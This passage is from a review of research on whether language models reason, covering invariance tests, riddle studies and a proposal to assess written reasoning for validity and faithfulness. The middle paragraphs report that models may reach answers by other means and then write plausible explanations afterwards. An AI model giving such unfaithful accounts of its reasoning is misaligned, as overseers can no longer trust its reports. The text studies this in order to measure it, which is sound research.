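Researchers who agree on the size of a gap may still disagree about whether the model reasons. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect a true reasoner to get the same result when only the names change. Similarly, Nezhurina and colleagues regard large swings in accuracy between versions of equal structure and difficulty as a failure to generalise, even in reasoning models that do clearly better than others. The argument is that a solution depends on a problem's structure, so if the result changes while the structure stays the same, something else must have influenced the answer.

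This is a reasonable test of a perfect method, but a solver can use a sound method and still make mistakes, as people do. In the riddle study, many people took the question too literally and missed the trick, although they did well when there was no trick. If a changed result proved that a solver wasn't reasoning, many people would also count as not reasoning.

Fascendini and colleagues respond that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. People changed their approach more between the two kinds of riddle, while models often kept looking for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers also consider the objection that it is rational to expect a trick in a question that looks like a riddle, but answer that a model should still check whether the question needs one. That seems fair for the cowboy riddle, since the end of the question states that the cowboy left on Monday. The mistakes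 show that the models used the wrong approach on these questions, but they don't show that the models have no other approach.

In their May 2026 guide, Nwadike and colleagues propose judging reasoning by its steps. They define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects the question to the answer. Each step depends on the ones before it, and so does the decision to stop. A correct final answer can't show whether such a search took place, so they recommend checking two properties of the written steps.

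A chain of reasoning is *valid* if each step is correct and consistent with the rest, and *faithful* if the model relied on the steps to reach its answer. In the letter problem, a model might write that James produces 12 pages a week and then multiply by 52 to get 624. If researchers change the 12 to 15 and let the model continue, a faithful chain should lead to 780. If the model still answers 624, the written step probably had little influence on its answer.

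Critics object that written reasoning often fails this kind of test, because a model may reach its answer in some other way and write a plausible explanation afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens but treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve. They reject examining a model's internal states instead, because outside researchers can't access these in many leading models. The written reasoning isn't always available either. For example, de Haan and colleagues had only a summary of Claude's.

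Some evidence supports the critics. Liu and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the GSM8K problems in several languages on its first attempt without writing any steps. Another model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then continued at length. Some of the later steps may have been useful checks, but others may not have affected the answer.

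A model can also meet one standard and fail the other. For example, it may solve the letter problem with valid, faithful steps but fail the test of invariance because it makes a multiplication error on the crates. A model that has memorised one worked solution and can insert new names and numbers passes that test, and its steps may be valid and even faithful. Its limitation would show only on a problem that requires a different solution.
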